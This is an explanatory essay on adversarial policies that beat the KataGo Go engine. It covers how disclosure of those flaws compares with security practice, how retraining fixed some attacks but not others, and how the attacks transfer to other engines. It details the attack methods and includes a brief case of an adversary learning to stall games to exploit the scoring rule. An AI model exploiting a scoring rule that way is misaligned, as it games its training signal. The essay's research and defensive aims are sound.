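It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the network's structure and how much from a lack of training examples. Tests on transformers could help settle this.

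### What others need to check a flaw

The early win rates for the pass attack are hard to interpret without the search settings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reports that the adversary beat KataGo with search more than 50% of the time in its abstract for one NeurIPS workshop, and more than 80% of the time in its abstract for the other. Both abstracts describe KataGo as using enough search to be "near-superhuman", but neither gives the number of visits.

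The result also depends on which version of the network is tested. By the end of its training against the newest network, the pass adversary won only about 22% of its games against the older network it had first trained against. Someone who tested the attack on that older network would have concluded that it was much weaker than the researchers reported.

Other settings can hide a flaw completely. The cyclic adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, so a tester using the popular 9-by-9 board would have missed it. A useful report of a flaw in a Go engine therefore includes the board size, the scoring rules, the number of visits and search threads, and any optional features that were on.

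Readers also need to know the number of trials, because a high success rate in a few games can leave a lot of uncertainty. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the same method that the researchers used for their graphs:

| Test | Games won | Likely range of the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pelrine against JBXKata005 | 14 of 15 | 68% to 99.8% |
| Cyclic adversary against KataGo with 1 million visits | 41 of 50 | 69% to 91% |
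| Cyclic adversary against KataGo with 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 | 96% to 98% |

Even the lower end of the range for Pelrine's win rate is remarkable, since people almost never beat such programs. But 15 games would be too few to tell whether a repair had reduced his win rate from 93% to 80%.

Finally, other people need a practical way to reproduce the failure. Published code lets them repeat the whole experiment, but retraining the cyclic adversary would take thousands of GPU-days. A game record is much easier to use, because a developer can load the position just before the decisive mistake, run the same version of KataGo with the same settings, and see whether it still chooses the losing move.

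## How the developer and the public were told

A developer can use such a game record only after someone sends or publishes it, so whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell, and when. People in software security have argued about this for decades, because the details that help a developer repair a program can also help an attacker.

### The options in software security

Much of the usual advice on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) comes from the *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its publisher, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

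A finder who chooses full disclosure publishes all the details of the flaw, typically including code that demonstrates the attack, and may not warn the developer first. The reasoning, as described in CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, is that users learn how serious the problem is and can press for a repair, and other researchers get enough detail to confirm the flaw for themselves.

At the other extreme, the finder or the developer keeps the flaw secret and hopes that attackers won't discover it. There is little public data on flaws that stay secret, so it is hard to know how often this works. A developer can also repair the flaw and tell only its customers. That is often impractical for open-source software, whose developers usually have no list of the people who downloaded it.

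In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes later, ideally once a fix is available. If users need to protect themselves in the meantime, the finder and developer can publish a warning that leaves out the details an attacker would need.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Two international standards describe the developer's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 the investigation and repair in between. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adapts the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 30111 and divides the work into more phases.

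The finder first sends the developer a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The developer acknowledges the report, and they discuss when to publish. If the developer doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in. Because some reports leave out essential details or describe known problems, the developer then tries to confirm the flaw and decides how urgent it is. Next, the developer prepares a fix or a workaround, which the finder may test.

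When the fix is ready, the developer publishes an advisory, a notice describing the flaw and what users should do about it. The finder can publish the technical details at the same time or somewhat later. Users remain exposed until they install the fix.

The disclosure plan may have to change at any point, for example because someone else finds the same flaw or details leak. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that attackers are not bound by any agreement between finder and developer. CERT/CC's reasons to publish early include attackers already using the flaw and a developer who doesn't respond or denies that the flaw exists. Its reasons to hold back include a severe threat to safety-critical systems and a developer who is making progress in good faith but needs more time.

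### How deadlines work

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that deadline, but CERT/CC may move the date if attackers are using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires a change to an established standard.

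Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to make a fix available. If a developer meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If no fix is available by day 90, the team publishes then, but it may agree to wait until day 120 if the developer has promised a fix within another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw against users, the developer has seven days instead of 90.

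In a trial that began on 29 July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the developer, the product and the relevant dates but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explained on the team's behalf that many companies use other developers' code in their products, and may not add a fix until long after the original developer has it ready. With early notice, these companies can look out for the fix.

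The trial was still running in late 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 of that year's reports as open and within their deadlines. Another six had missed their deadlines, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. Developers had closed 57 more, about half within 42 days.

CERT/CC advises against hinting at unpublished flaws because, in its experience, a skilled person can find a flaw knowing only which feature contains it. Willis says Project Zero holds back anything that would materially help an attacker. The risk probably depends on how specific the notice is. Project Zero's list often names only a broad component, such as "Image Codecs", which leaves an attacker with a lot of code to search.

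### The case for and against deadlines

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let developers decide when flaws were published. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes then took over six months and that some flaws were never repaired. Such delays are harmful because attackers regularly discover the same flaws independently, and a publication deadline gives developers a reason to act sooner.

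Developers usually meet the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws in Project Zero's figures for February 2015 to July 2025, developers fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14 days. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years. The deadlines may not have caused this improvement, because companies may have been putting more effort into security anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, which may have delayed repairs to other flaws.

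If a developer misses the deadline, publication exposes users who have no fix to install. Project Zero responds that its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could usually manage without the report. This argument is stronger for some flaws than others, and it doesn't apply when the published material is already a complete attack that anyone can copy.

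A fixed deadline also gives developers the same time for a hard repair as for an easy one. CERT/CC calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation. A hurried fix may be faulty, and Project Zero has seen several first attempts that were incomplete or introduced another flaw. Project Zero has extended its deadline in ten of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

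### What Wu knew, and when

There is no record of the KataGo researchers waiting before they published most of their findings. The timeline separates what became public from what Wu had already seen.

| Date | What happened | What Wu had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2022 | The researchers published the pass attack | The public record shows no private report |
| By 30 November 2022 | A new version of the paper added the cyclic attack | He knew that networks misjudge loops, but the record does not show that he had the attack |
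| December 2022 | KataGo's training run began to include looped positions | The attack was already public |
| January 2023 | The researchers issued a revised preprint | The attack was already public |
| February 2024 | KataGo's developers added further positions to the training | – |
| June 2024 | The team published a second paper with new attacks | He had commented on an earlier draft |

The first preprint of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* thanks three people for feedback or Go analysis, and Wu is not among them. It cites a message about a bot's settings from Discord, where much of the computer Go community talks, so the researchers were using at least one of the community's channels before they published. This doesn't show that they told anyone there about the attack.

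In the November discussion of the *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* preprint, one of the researchers wrote that the team was working on attacks that won by other means and that early results were promising. Wu could have learned from this that more attacks were coming, but not how they would work. CERT/CC would probably count the comment as the kind of hint it warns against, although it contained almost nothing a reader could use.

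The cyclic attack spread quickly. Users discussed it in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, where one thanked the Go community's Discord servers for passing on the news so fast. Another posted a short picture guide to the trap. Soon a user reported beating a KataGo bot limited to 50 search steps per move.

Wu also discussed the problem publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts KataGo's code, in two threads that began on 27 November and 16 December. He wrote in *Ars Technica article about go* that a "very early experiment" with looped positions was under way. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*, a page from the organisation where several of the researchers worked, dates the change to December 2022, so work on the repair began within about a month of the attack's publication.

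The researchers gave Wu more game records than they had published. No dated document shows when he received them, so they are not evidence that he had details of the attack in advance.

Wu later wrote that he had given the team a little feedback on an earlier draft of the second paper, so he had probably seen at least some of the findings before they became public. He cannot have known about all of them for long, because FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes attacks on a KataGo network from December 2023, only about six months before the paper appeared.

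### How this compares with security practice

As far as the record shows, the researchers used full disclosure for both attacks in 2022. They published their code and example games along with the findings.

If the researchers had instead reported the cyclic attack to Wu on 30 November and kept it private, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have fallen on 14 January 2023 and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on 28 February. Wu started changing the training before either date, which would have been quick enough for a security team. The retrained networks later beat the original attack but not a modified version, so both deadlines would have passed without a complete fix.

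The pass attack would probably have become public soon even under security rules. According to a commenter who followed the talk on Discord, Wu was not worried about the attack because it arose only in artificial situations and search almost completely fixed it. When a developer decides not to fix a flaw, Project Zero stops treating the report as confidential and publishes it with its own assessment of the developer's response.

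A private report might have improved the first paper's accuracy more than KataGo's security. A week or two of private discussion could have caught the disputed result at 64 visits before it appeared in the abstract. It could also have prompted the researchers to explain the scoring rules from the start, as one of them later said they should have done.

### Was it reasonable to publish at once?

The harm was mainly lost games. The person who started the forum thread worried that players would use the pass attack to inflate their ranks, but others soon pointed out that the server's rules prevented this. The cyclic attack could work under those rules, so publishing it did make cheating easier. Project Zero's argument about incomplete attacks does not justify publishing the attack, because the game records showed the whole method and people learned to play it by hand. But a server can correct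 a player's rank or switch off a bot. After the earlier case of early passing on the same server, the bots were back within a few days.

It is less clear how much the project's reliance on volunteers favours publication. Open discussion let users test positions and follow the repair, which a small project could not easily have organised in private. But an unpaid developer may need more time than a company and has no support staff to answer the questions that follow. Project Zero holds that open-source projects and their users are best placed to decide how to distribute fixes. By the same reasoning, the researchers could have asked Wu what he preferred, with little effort.

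The repair needed examples of looped positions, and Wu wrote that the adversary made them much easier to generate. The researchers could have sent him the games or the program privately, so he didn't need the examples to be public.

Secrecy would have been difficult once the repair started, though, because the games from KataGo's main training run are public, and anyone who followed the run closely could have worked out what Wu was trying to repair. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a user announced the change and linked to one of the new training games with a looped group.

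A rough calculation shows what a delay has to achieve. Suppose attackers cause harm H per day while they can use a flaw. If the finder publishes at once, they use it for the F days until a fix arrives. If the finder waits for the fix, there is a probability p that attackers discover the flaw anyway, and the repair may take longer, say G days, because the developer feels less pressure. Leaving aside users who install the fix late, the delay prevents this much harm on average:

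H × (F − p × G)

If publication leads to a fix in 30 days and a private report leads to one in 90, waiting reduces the harm only if p is below one third. That reduction must also outweigh the delay for other researchers, who cannot check or build on the finding in the meantime. The KataGo team had submitted the paper to ICLR, where anyone could read the reviews before the process ended, so a private period might also have meant postponing the submission.

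For KataGo, the harm that a delay could have prevented (H) was close to zero, so even a modest gain from open discussion outweighed it. Publishing without an embargo was therefore reasonable. Telling Wu shortly beforehand would still have been better, mainly because he could have checked the claims.

### When a delay would be warranted

Greater potential harm would be the most important reason to tell a developer about a weakness privately before making it public. The first preprint names automated financial trading and autonomous vehicles as areas where a similar failure could have dire consequences. Someone who could make a vehicle misjudge its surroundings at will should tell its developer privately first.

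For a delay in publication to help, someone must also be able to use the time to reduce the risk. An operator might take the system out of service or restrict what it does while the developer works on a repair. If nobody can act, the delay only postpones the exposure, and attackers may find the flaw in the meantime.

The developer would also need a way to work on the repair privately. A company that retrains a network on its own machines can keep the flaw private until the new version is ready. In an open project like KataGo, where training games are public, the embargo would protect users only until the first games revealing the flaw appeared, unless the developers moved that part of the training to a private run.

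A volunteer maintainer might need a longer deadline or help with the repair. But whether to delay disclosure at all should depend on how much harm the flaw could do, not on whether the project has paid staff.

Evidence that attackers were already using the flaw would shorten any delay in disclosure. But the moderator who dealt with the early-passing trick on the Online Go Server shut down the bots without publishing the method, and still withheld the technical details when describing the case about two years later. So operators who can switch a system off may be able to protect users without publishing the attack.

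### KataGo's public channels and what a private one would add

People discuss KataGo's weaknesses in Go forums, on Discord and in public GitHub threads. Someone who finds a weakness can quickly reach Wu and other knowledgeable users there, and anyone can correct a mistake. In the forum thread, for instance, a user posted two images of KataGo's search and labelled one as from before the training on loops. Wu replied that it came from a network about 21 versions into that training and explained how others could compare the networks themselves.

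Informal channels make it harder to establish later who knew what. Readers outside Discord learned of Wu's reaction to the pass attack second-hand, and people who were not on the server at the time may struggle to find or date the original messages. A formal report with a dated acknowledgement would have settled whether Wu knew about either attack before publication.

A private channel would also let finders and developers check a result and agree on a publication date. A short exchange would usually be enough for another weakness in how KataGo plays Go. A conventional security flaw in the software would be more serious, because volunteers run KataGo's program on their own computers and connect it to a shared training server. A flaw that let an attacker run other code on those computers could expose the volunteers' files. The developers could repair such a flaw without thousands of public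 examples, so a deadline of 45 or 90 days would make sense.

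## What retraining repaired and what it left open

A programmer can repair a conventional security flaw by changing the faulty code. KataGo's early passing allowed a similar repair, because a rule about passing is easy to write. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list a setting that version 1.16.0 added for positions where a pass would end the game. With enough visits, the setting makes the search properly examine both passing and playing on. It is on by default and changes only the search, so it can help even if the network still misjudges these positions.

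KataGo's misjudgement of loops comes from the network's parameters, which also produce its good judgements of ordinary groups, so there is no faulty line of code to fix. A programmer could write a routine to detect loops, much as KataGo already has one for ladders. But the routine would also have to work out whether a loop was in danger, which depends on the liberties and eyes of the loop, the group inside it and the groups around it. This would duplicate most of the work of the network and the search. Wu therefore tried to correct the network's judgement by training it on more examples.

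### Starting games from problem positions

Wu was already doing this for other blind spots. He invited players to send him corner openings that KataGo misread in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, written under his online name, lightvector (2021). About once a month, he had some of KataGo's self-play games start from positions like these.

KataGo plays the game out and learns from it as it does from any other self-play game, without Wu specifying the right move. If KataGo overlooks a good move but rates it highly once it is on the board, training makes the network more likely to suggest it next time.

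He also explained that in a useful example, the network gives the right move a probability below 5%, ideally below 2%, the search takes unusually long to find the move, and KataGo's evaluation jumps once it does. Sometimes the real blind spot is a later move in the same sequence, so Wu posted an illustrated guide to finding it.

He used the same routine for loops. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the team's second paper, reports that at first 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. As Go players found other kinds of loop, further positions raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

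Even the initial share was large compared with Wu's estimate of fewer than one natural game in a thousand. If that estimate also holds for self-play, the new positions increased the number of such games by at least 80%.

KataGo can learn from these games even though both sides misjudge the loop at first. When the capture is only a few moves away, the search can find it, and the network learns to recognise the danger at that stage. In later games the search can then detect the danger slightly earlier, and the correction should gradually extend back towards the decisive mistake.

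### Zero wins in 50 games

The original adversary's win rate fell sharply after several hundred million steps of retraining. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, which had trained on loops for about five months. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the adversary even without search. The 2022 network, also playing without search, had lost every game.

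If the adversary's true win rate is p, the chance that it loses 50 games in a row is

(1 − p)^50

An adversary with a true win rate of 6% would have about a 4.5% chance of winning none of the 50 games. The result makes a true win rate above about 6% unlikely, but only for the adversary tested. An attacker can train another one, and the 50 games give no upper bound on how often it would win.

Retraining had almost eliminated the original adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the May 2023 network, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. This took a fairly small amount of further training, about 1,155 GPU-days on top of the original 2,223.

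### What would count as a repair

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending a Go program: training on looped positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. They judged the results by three standards.

Under their standard of human robustness, a program should not make losing mistakes that a person would avoid. It fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments in a game chosen by an all-knowing observer, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result without hindsight. All the defended programs failed. Against a typical cyclic attack, an amateur would capture the small group inside the loop before the loop itself was captured.

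The second standard is the minimum computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games without using more search than its victim. Nobody can test every training method, so experiments can only set an upper limit on this minimum. For a 50% win rate, it is at most the computing power used to train the victim, because a program wins half its games against a copy of itself. An adversary that wins more than half its games after being trained with a tenth of that computing power therefore reveals a serious weakness.

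The last standard is how quickly extra search visits help a defended program against an adversary, compared with how quickly they help it against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. Every defended program needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy.

The table shows how the new adversaries performed using 600 visits per move. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including any earlier versions it built on, with that used to train its victim.

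| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute relative to victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
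| KataGo, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds | "Atari" cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Network after nine rounds | "Stalling" cyclic | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

These percentages use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than the first paper used. The estimate for the 2022 network rose from 15,881 to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the original cyclic attack's share from 14% to 10%.

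### The gift attack

By December 2023 KataGo had trained on looped positions for a year. To look for a different weakness, the researchers started from an early version of their adversary that did not yet rely on loops. After about 1,700 more GPU-days of training, it had learned what they call the gift attack.

The attack depends on superko, a rule against moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary first sets up a group that looks dead inside KataGo's territory. KataGo then plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but superko forbids it here because it would recreate an earlier position. The adversary uses the extra move to make a second eye, so the group can no longer be captured.

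In one game described by FAR AI, KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. At move 344 it made a gift that revived one group, and at move 366 it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and lost its lead.

KataGo should have been able to avoid this, since it trained with superko and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the second paper, he suggested that the network had generalised too far. The same shape often appears in ordinary games and is harmless there, because the stones are played in a different order and superko doesn't matter.

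The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a mistake about a loop. It was also hard for a person to exploit. Pelrine won with the gift attack when KataGo played without search, but several attempts failed when it searched with 256 or 512 visits.

The year of training on loops probably didn't cause this weakness. When the researchers told Wu about it, he checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions.

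### Two more cyclic attacks on KataGo

The researchers also trained the adversary that had reached 47% for another 1,098 GPU-days against a series of newer KataGo networks. This retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network.

This adversary almost always built the same pattern of stones inside the loop. The researchers suspect KataGo's training had closed off other versions of the attack and forced the adversary to specialise. Pelrine's experience also suggests the attack had become harder. He had won almost every game with the original attack, but he needed more than 20 attempts to win with this one at 512 visits. He finally won by making his last threat against the loop look like an ordinary attempt to capture other stones.

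In February 2024, KataGo's training began to include positions from both new attacks. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The drop was faster than the one after the first repair.

The researchers needed only 293 more GPU-days to find another attack that worked. They again started from the adversary that had reached 47% and trained it against the May 2024 network, which had taken 41,511 GPU-days to train. The new adversary made larger, longer loops. They stopped the run while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim with more search were starting to take a lot of compute.

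The large-loop attack also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained specifically against that network won 27%. The weakness therefore existed before the February repair, though the previous search had missed it. Pelrine also learned this version more easily, beating the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

Retraining made search a better defence. With 10 million visits per move, the 2022 network still lost 72% of its games to the original adversary, while the May 2024 network lost 56% to the new adversary with only 65,536. But at 200 visits a second on a graphics card, 65,536 visits take about five and a half minutes per move, which is longer than many users would ever give KataGo.

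### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs had followed each published attack by weeks or months. The researchers tried to speed this up by alternately training a victim and an adversary, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until it could beat the latest adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

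During its part of each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. That 18% is a much larger share than in KataGo's own training. A victim learns less from each full game against an adversary than from carefully chosen positions, but this method doesn't need a Go expert to choose positions.

With 256 visits, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each new adversary, and it could still beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, though, even against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

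The defence also made the network weaker at ordinary Go. The original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the network from the ninth round when both used 4,096 visits. The adversary games may not explain all of the lost strength, because the researchers also left out several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple.

After the ninth defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. They also trained two adversaries separately from the series, to see what an outsider could do with access only to the original and final networks.

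One of these, the "atari" adversary, is named after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo's stones form a long loop, held together by pairs of stones with a gap between them. The adversary then threatens to split one of the pairs. KataGo could capture stones in response, but it fills the gap instead, which uses up the loop's last spare liberty and loses the whole loop. At 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%.

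The other adversary passes for its first few moves, so the researchers call it the stalling adversary. When playing White, the victim could win at once by passing in reply, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. *Iterated adversarial training* notes that changing the setting defeats the attack, though the researchers expect that training with the other setting would have produced a different attack. This adversary's win rate also fell with more search, from 91% to 5% at 4,096 visits.

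The nine rounds of retraining gave better protection against a new attack when the victim searched deeply, but little when it searched less. At 256 visits, the atari adversary passed a 60% win rate after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had against the unprotected network.

All the adversaries in the series attacked loops, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who could defend against one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to defend against them all, but the network had to learn many of the variations separately.

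Some rounds also made the network look safer than it was. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly once their victims used 16 or more visits. The ninth adversary beat all three victims, even at 4,096 visits. If the researchers had stopped after the eighth round, they might have mistaken a weak adversary for a successful defence.

### A network without convolutions

The remaining defence used a different kind of network, a transformer. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, made up mainly of the local layers that Wu thought might miscount a loop's liberties. A transformer does not rely on such layers, so it might avoid the problem.

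The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on its own games, using 563 GPU-days. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played about as well as the strongest professionals. *Vision transformer* reports that with 65,536 visits the model won a game against the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and split two with the 4-dan professional Ryan Li.

Li won the first game after the transformer misplayed a complicated corner opening, and they avoided that opening in the second. KataGo once had trouble with the same opening, so Wu added positions to its training to correct this. The transformer was not trained on those positions. Repairs that depend on special training examples do not automatically carry over to a new type of network.

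The original cyclic adversary loses to amateurs, but with no further training it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack at that level of search.

In total, training the adversary took more than four times the compute used to train the transformer, and even the additional training took 73% as much. The attack was therefore not low-compute by the researchers' own standard. The way the adversary won, the original adversary's occasional success and Pelrine's win are better evidence of a weakness.

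### What this does to the explanation

The experiment shows that a network can have this weakness without convolutional layers. Wu could still be right about how convolutional networks count liberties, because a transformer might make a similar mistake for another reason, and nobody has traced the error inside this one. The researchers also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

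They suggest self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games and never encounter the positions that would correct it. Their transformer was also trained through self-play, so the result fits this idea but doesn't test it separately.

Another experiment suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness either. For *ResTNet* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues (neither is KataGo's David Wu) trained two networks on a million games between strong human amateurs. One used only convolutional layers, and the other, called ResTNet, had transformer layers placed at intervals among them.

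Both networks then played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained loops. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games, even though that network had never trained through self-play, and beat ResTNet in 23.9%. ResTNet also predicted more accurately who would own each point on the board.

The all-convolutional result suggests that the weakness may come from the rarity of large loops in both human games and self-play. But the test began after the loops had formed, so it does not show how often the adversary could have created one from an empty board.

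Mixing the two kinds of layer helped in these positions. The improvement may come partly from better play in general, since ResTNet beat the convolutional network in about 57% of their games. More importantly, the researchers tested ResTNet against an existing adversary and didn't train a new one to beat it, so the 23.9% figure has the same limitation as KataGo's 0 in 50.

### The weakness today

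Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But in the interview published by Go Magic, he called the underlying problem unsolved because no one knows how to make a network handle loops reliably.

In his comment under *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists about ten ways in which loops can differ. Loops vary in size, in whether their stones connect firmly, and in whether they have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The loop may be racing to capture another group, trying to make eyes, or both, and it may have another loop inside it. Even with only two possibilities for each, ten features would give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

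Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn most of what it needs. Too little of that knowledge carries over to loops. Wu expects an adversary to find one or two weak combinations more or less by chance and then keep using them.

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, work on blind spots continued through 2025, and Go networks in general remain relatively weak in positions with very large groups. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, but there appears to be no published test of them against a cyclic adversary.

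The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new networks are safe. The new networks may still do better, especially if their training includes the looped positions that the earlier one's training lacked. A useful test would be to play the existing adversaries against the new networks and then train a new adversary against each one. A low win rate for the existing adversaries alone would not settle whether the networks are safe.

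### Could enough examples solve it?

Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may fully protect it. Their main reason is that defending against a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days, or about 31 per round. Training the adversaries took 5,114, or about 568 per round, which is 18 times as much.

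Finding the attacks to train on is the difficult part. If each of the 1,024 combinations above needed its own adversary, and each adversary took the average amount of compute, the search would take about 582,000 GPU-days, nearly 27 times the compute used to train the 2022 KataGo network. The real figure could be much lower, since one repair may cover several combinations. It could also be higher, because many features have more than two possibilities and separate searches may find the same attack.

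Finding attacks takes human supervision as well as computing power. While training the gift adversary, the researchers noticed that it was dragging out many games to the 900-move limit. The training program then scored the board as it stood, so the adversary could have learned to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. The researchers started counting these games as losses, which cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

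A large collection of varied attacks would be more practical if they were easier to find. Hand-made positions avoid the need to train an adversary for every example, but people have to think of the right cases. Alternatively, fewer attacks would be needed if a training method helped the network apply what it learned from one loop to others. The results so far show little sign of this, since the May 2024 network and the ninth-round network both lost to new loops after training on many others.

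The researchers also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied group of opponents, or that aim more directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Such methods have worked in other games, including Stratego, but the team did not test them in Go. Another option is to keep updating the victim while attackers look for weaknesses. The operator of an online service could do this centrally, but a downloaded copy of KataGo would need a way to receive the updates.

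## Shared weaknesses, old copies and the spread of a fix

A retrained KataGo network protects only the people who install it. Copies downloaded earlier remain vulnerable, as do other Go engines with the same weakness.

### Which other engines have the weakness

Wang and colleagues played their cyclic adversary against two other superhuman engines, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 97.3% against KataGo. It won these games the same way, by capturing loops.

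The adversary plans its traps by predicting its opponent's replies, and in these games it was still predicting KataGo's, even though it was playing other engines. Connecting it to those engines' networks would have taken a lot of programming, and the researchers were not sure it would help. David Wu thought differences in style might make loops somewhat easier or harder to form against a given engine. But he thought the gap was mostly because nobody had trained the adversary against these two engines, and he expected an adversary trained against them to win consistently.

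People adapted the attack more successfully than the program did. Besides Pelrine's win against Leela Zero, other players have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is a closed Chinese engine, so the players who beat it could not train an adversary on their own copy, but the games against KataGo had already shown how the attack works. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could learn an attack on other open systems and then use it on closed ones.

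The evidence about Golaxy, another Chinese engine, is weaker. A video shows it misjudging prepared positions that contain loops, but this alone doesn't show that an opponent could create such positions in a real game. *Vision transformer* lists Golaxy among the engines open to cyclic attacks but describes no win against it.

The table separates the kinds of evidence, with a dash where the researchers reported none.

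| Engine | Wins by the adversary trained on KataGo | Wins by people | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 6.1% | Yes | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Sai | – | Yes | – |
| FineArt | – | Yes | Yes |
| Golaxy | – | – | Yes |
| MiniGo | – | – | Yes |

### Why a 3.5% win rate matters

A win rate of 3.5% sounds like a failed attack. The Elo rating system, which converts win rates into differences in strength, gives a better idea of how surprising it is. If one player is rated D points below another, the weaker player's expected win rate is

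p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Solving for D gives

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.035, D is about 580 points. For the 6.1% against Leela Zero, it is about 475.

At the time of this comparison, the top-ranked human was rated 3,828. A player rated 580 points lower, at about 3,250, would have ranked among the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so someone who beat it in 3.5% of games by ordinary play would be at least a strong professional.

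The adversary, however, loses to weak amateurs. A player rated 2,000 Elo points below an engine should win about one game in 100,000, and the gap between a novice and ELF OpenGo is probably larger than that, so ordinary luck can't explain the adversary's wins. The wins don't make it a professional-level player either. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that anyone who can sometimes beat a very strong opponent will nearly always beat a weak one, and this isn't true of the adversary.

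A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. With a 3.5% chance in each game, the chance of at least one win in 20 games is

1 − 0.965^20 = 51%

This would hardly matter in a Go tournament, but it would matter much more for a system where failed attempts carry no penalty and a single success does lasting damage.

### Whom to tell about a shared flaw

When several systems share a flaw, the finder has to decide which developers to tell, and in what order. The most useful people to tell are those who can reduce the harm. For the cyclic attack, Wu could retrain KataGo, and FineArt's owner could replace the network on its own servers. An older research engine such as ELF OpenGo may have nobody left to retrain it.

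Waiting for an inactive project to reply would only delay the warning to its users. The finder could instead contact people who still run the engine, such as the owners of bots on Go servers, who can switch to another program. If nobody can identify them, a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

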